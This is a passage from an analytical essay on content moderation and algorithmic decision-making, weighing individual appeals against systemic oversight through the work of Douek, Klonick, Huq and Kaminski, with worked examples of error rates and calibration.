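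However, these measures aren't specific to monitoring afterwards. A moderator who reviews a post in advance can choose a warning label, and so can someone who decides a complaint. Human rights law doesn't rule them out either, since its proportionality test considers whether a milder restriction would have been enough.

A milder measure can also do more damage overall if the platform applies it more widely. Suppose every post would normally get 100 views. If the platform deletes 1,000 posts, 10% of them wrongly, innocent users lose 10,000 views. If it instead demotes 5,000 posts, 30% of them wrongly, and each loses 80% of its views, innocent users lose 120,000.

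Demotion is also harder to contest, because users may mistake it for a lack of interest in their posts. The monitoring team then receives fewer complaints that could help it find mistakes. EU law requires platforms to tell users why they reduced a post's visibility, which solves this problem if platforms comply. Where platforms give no notice, users whose posts are openly labelled may be better protected than those whose posts are quietly demoted.

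### Douek on trumps and probabilities

Douek gives a fuller defence of judging moderation as a system. Platforms at first presumed that a post should stay up unless it fell into a narrow forbidden category, an approach she calls "posts-as-trumps". The presumption wasn't absolute, since platforms always removed some lawful speech. She argues that the principles of proportionality and probability have replaced this approach, and that platforms should apply them openly.

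The proportionality test weighs speech against other interests in a fixed order. The platform must state its restriction in advance and give a legitimate purpose. The restriction must serve that purpose, go no further than necessary and do no harm out of proportion to the purpose's importance. Deleting the woman's video fails this test early, because removing a condemnation of racist abuse doesn't protect anyone from racist abuse. But Douek accepts that platforms can't apply the test to every post. They have to apply it to rules, and a rule against racist abuse that exempts quotation passes easily, even if the software misapplies it to her video.

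Probability concerns those misapplications. In March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people exploiting the pandemic. Its software then blocked volunteers who were sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements kept running. Douek thinks that because such a ban will always produce mistakes, the useful questions are what error rate is acceptable and whether the platform should prefer to block some volunteers or miss some scammers.

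She recognises that platforms could use this as an excuse. In August 2020, Facebook left up a militia's event page that asked people to bring weapons to a protest in Kenosha, Wisconsin. Mark Zuckerberg called this an "operational mistake". It later emerged that users had reported the event 455 times, accounting for 66% of all reports about events that day. Facebook had presented a failure of its reporting system as one unlucky error. Accepting that mistakes are inevitable therefore requires much more openness about how often they happen and why.

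Critics of balancing object that the competing interests have no common unit. The US judge Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek replies that applying rules based on fixed categories also involves weighing interests, only less visibly. She admits that platforms have no democratic mandate for balancing and little competence at it, but she sees no way to avoid it.

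Douek's argument supports Dietrich's premise that some mistakes are unavoidable, but it gives less support to his rejection of individual remedies. She notes that people expect some form of due process, and that nearly every large platform ends up offering appeals as a result.

#### Systems thinking and its critics

Douek is more critical of individual remedies in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, which describes moderation as "mass speech administration" and argues that correcting individual errors is too limited a way to govern it. A Jotwell review compares the view of moderation she rejects to a Roman emperor deciding a gladiator's fate with his thumb. Her proposals include annual moderation plans, quality assurance and audits. She told Tech Policy Press that the article came from frustration with endless stories about single posts, though she considers those decisions really important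 too.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a system but objects to treating individual protections as an alternative to systemic reform. Decisions about single posts are part of the system, and moderators' rulings feed back into the automated filters. She worries that Douek's approach could undo protections that users and campaigners fought hard for. Klonick is also defending her own earlier work, which Douek criticises, but her point doesn't depend on who described moderation correctly first.

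The Colombian police cartoon case supports both positions. Moderators granted 210 appeals but left the faulty database entry in place, which is the kind of failure that worries Douek. Yet those appeals helped trigger the alert that could have led Meta to the entry. Without a complaint procedure, the company would have lost one of its best signals of the error.

Klonick also objects that plans and audits could become "theater", which is Douek's criticism of transparency reports and appeals. She also cites research by Ethan Bernstein, who found that observing factory workers more closely can lead them to hide more of what they do. The audits under the Digital Services Act give her some support, since most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents.

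Klonick also objects to a government agency that would oversee the "quality" of moderation. Douek admits that people disagree deeply about what quality means, but writes, "The only thing worse than trying to define 'quality' is not trying." Klonick considers it dangerous to let a government enforce an undefined standard on its citizens' speech, especially in the least visible part of moderation.

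The danger would depend largely on the agency's powers. An agency can make a platform publish its error rate for each language without deciding what people may say, but it would be deciding that if it accepted a 2% error rate for posts supporting the government and 20% for calls to protest.

Klonick also concedes that individual decisions are poor signals for changing the system, and that at this scale remedies often come too late and offer too little. The two scholars therefore disagree more about what would happen to appeals if regulators focused elsewhere than about whether appeals are enough.

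American welfare law went through a similar debate in the 1970s. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Supreme Court required a hearing before the state cut off someone's benefits. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, the Yale scholar Jerry Mashaw responded by describing a "management side of due process". He argued that fair hearings wouldn't make decisions accurate enough, so agencies also needed quality assurance. His position is more modest than Dietrich's because he wanted to keep the hearings.

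### Huq's right to a well-calibrated decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines several possible grounds for requiring a human decision. People might be more accurate, those affected might need to take part and receive reasons, or machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned, too general or harmful to third parties. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. He instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises his aim as "better machines rather than their substitution with humans", though he concedes that people may do better at some decisions.

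Huq writes about governments, but the idea is easy to apply to platforms. Suppose 1,000 videos score 0.96 and 960 of them break the rule. The software is perfectly calibrated at that score, but 40 people still lose lawful videos. If the woman is simply one of the 40, nobody has violated her right to a well-calibrated decision.

She has a better claim if the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 videos show someone reading out a message and commenting on it, and only 15 of those 50 break the rule. For this kind of video, a score of 0.96 means a 30% chance of a violation, so the software is badly calibrated for people like her. But to prove this, she would need a sample of other people's deleted videos. Only the platform has those, so her individual right would depend on systemic monitoring or on a court order for the data.

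In an essay for the magazine Psyche, Huq also argues that appeals can increase the total number of errors. He says that letting students appeal individual grades tends to make the results more regressive, presumably because better-off students appeal more. For content moderation, suppose reviewers reverse 80% of the wrongful removals that users contest, but also 10% of the correct ones. Appeals then reduce errors only if more than one complaint in nine is justified. In the EU, platforms have reversed about 30% of contested decisions. If their reviewers reversed wrongful and correct decisions at these rates, about 29% of complaints were justified, and every 100 complaints corrected 23 mistakes and added seven. On these assumptions, appeals reduce errors on platforms overall, though they might increase them on a platform where almost all complaints are unjustified.

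Solove and Matsumi (2024) are more sceptical about machines. They argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms can't yet handle, and that a preference for quantifiable data changes the decision itself. But they also say people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Their argument therefore supports keeping some decisions away from software more than it supports having a moderator approve the software's proposals.

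A calibrated rule can still be wrong for a particular person. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes judging such rules by how far they take the individual into account, how uncertain they are and how much harm they do. In moderation, software might be allowed to delete a joke at a score of 0.96, while disabling an account would require greater certainty and a closer look at the person's circumstances. Unlike Huq's right, the right to be an exception would give someone who lost her account a claim even if the software made no more mistakes about people like her than about anyone else.

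Huq's argument raises a difficult question about hearings. A language model could read the woman's explanation and give her a specific answer, perhaps a better one than a hurried moderator would. She would then have reasons and a kind of hearing without a human decision. Whether she would also have respect depends on whether respect requires a person to consider what she said, which accuracy tests can't settle.

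### Kaminski's two-part approach

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) argues that people have three concerns about algorithmic decisions: errors and bias, whether the reasons behind a decision are legitimate, and the dignity of the person affected. She doesn't think any single approach can address all three, so she combines individual due process rights with regulation of the whole system. Dietrich mentions her proposal in a footnote but doesn't explain why his own stops short of it.

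Kaminski expects the two parts to help each other in some cases and conflict in others. In moderation, complaints can reveal faults that a small sample misses, and samples can protect people who never complain. The two compete for staff, but this conflict seems minor. If each review takes five minutes, having three people each check a sample of 3,460 removals takes as much work as reviewing about 10,400 complaints, which TikTok's EU users file in about three hours. A platform could therefore check regular samples without abandoning complaint review, although samples for hundreds of small groups would take much more work.

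Kaminski and Malgieri, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, connect the two parts through explanations at several levels. A platform could tell the woman why it deleted her video, tell users who quote abuse how often the software misjudges such posts, and give regulators its full test results. The second level would be especially useful to her, because if she knew that the software misjudged 70% of such videos, she would have a reason to complain and some evidence to support it.

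Compensation is another way to share the burden. Kaminski (2024) discusses the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, who wants data protection law to combine prohibitions that reduce risk with liability when harm occurs. Under a similar rule, a platform could keep using imperfect software but would have to pay the people it wronged. At one euro per mistake, the roughly 52.7 million wrongful removals that Meta estimated for the third quarter of 2025 would have cost it about €53 million. Payment wouldn't restore anyone's audience, and someone would still have to establish which removals were wrong. But it would at least stop one group from getting the benefits of a cheap system while another bears the burden.

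### Ex-ante review by the same standard

Respect for the individual doesn't automatically favour human review before action. Waiting for a reviewer harms the speaker if the post is held back, or the people it endangers if it stays online. Someone whose address stays online during the wait also has rights, and removing the post later can't undo an attack.

Review before deletion may also give the speaker little protection. The woman wouldn't know that someone was reviewing her video, so she couldn't explain it. If a hurried moderator heard the slur and clicked "confirm", a person would have taken part in the decision without considering her side. A careful answer to her complaint a day later might show her more respect, even though it came after the deletion.

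The case for review before action is much stronger for permanent account bans, which are rarer and do more harm. While a person decides, the platform can protect possible victims by hiding the dangerous post at once and briefly pausing new uploads. The owner can then respond before the platform bans the account. But even a short pause can hurt someone who runs a business through the account.

### Facts and values

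Douek hopes that proportionality can turn some disputes about values into disputes about facts, which are easier to resolve, but this only partly works for moderation.

| Disagreement | What evidence could show | What remains a question of values |
|---|---|---|
| Whether platforms can review complaints properly | The staff needed if more people complain | How much a platform should spend |
| Whether mistakes are occasional | How often the same users and groups lose posts | Whether a fair distribution matters more than a lower total |
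| Whether hate speech silences people | How its targets' posting changes when platforms remove more of it | How many wrongful removals are acceptable to keep one person from being silenced |
| Whether human reviewers help | How many mistakes they correct and add | Whether platforms owe users a human answer even when software is more accurate |
| Whether demotion is milder than deletion | How many views innocent users lose | Whether a platform may restrict speech without telling the speaker |

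Platforms already hold much of the evidence in the middle column, so some of these disputes persist mainly because the companies don't publish it. Others would continue even if everyone had complete information. Suppose one system leaves 100,000 wrongful removals a year uncorrected and answers no complaints, while another leaves 103,000 uncorrected but gives everyone who complains a careful reply from a person. Someone who counts only wrongful removals will choose the first, but someone who thinks people deserve an answer may choose the second. They might still choose it if it left 110,000 uncorrected, though probably not if it left a million.

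Kaminski argues that who interprets and enforces a law may matter as much as its content. Her example is the EU AI Act, which leaves much of the substance of its requirements for high-risk systems to standards organisations rather than public lawmakers. If the EU added content moderation to the high-risk list, as Dietrich proposes, a standards organisation could end up deciding how many wrongful removals a small dialect group has to tolerate.
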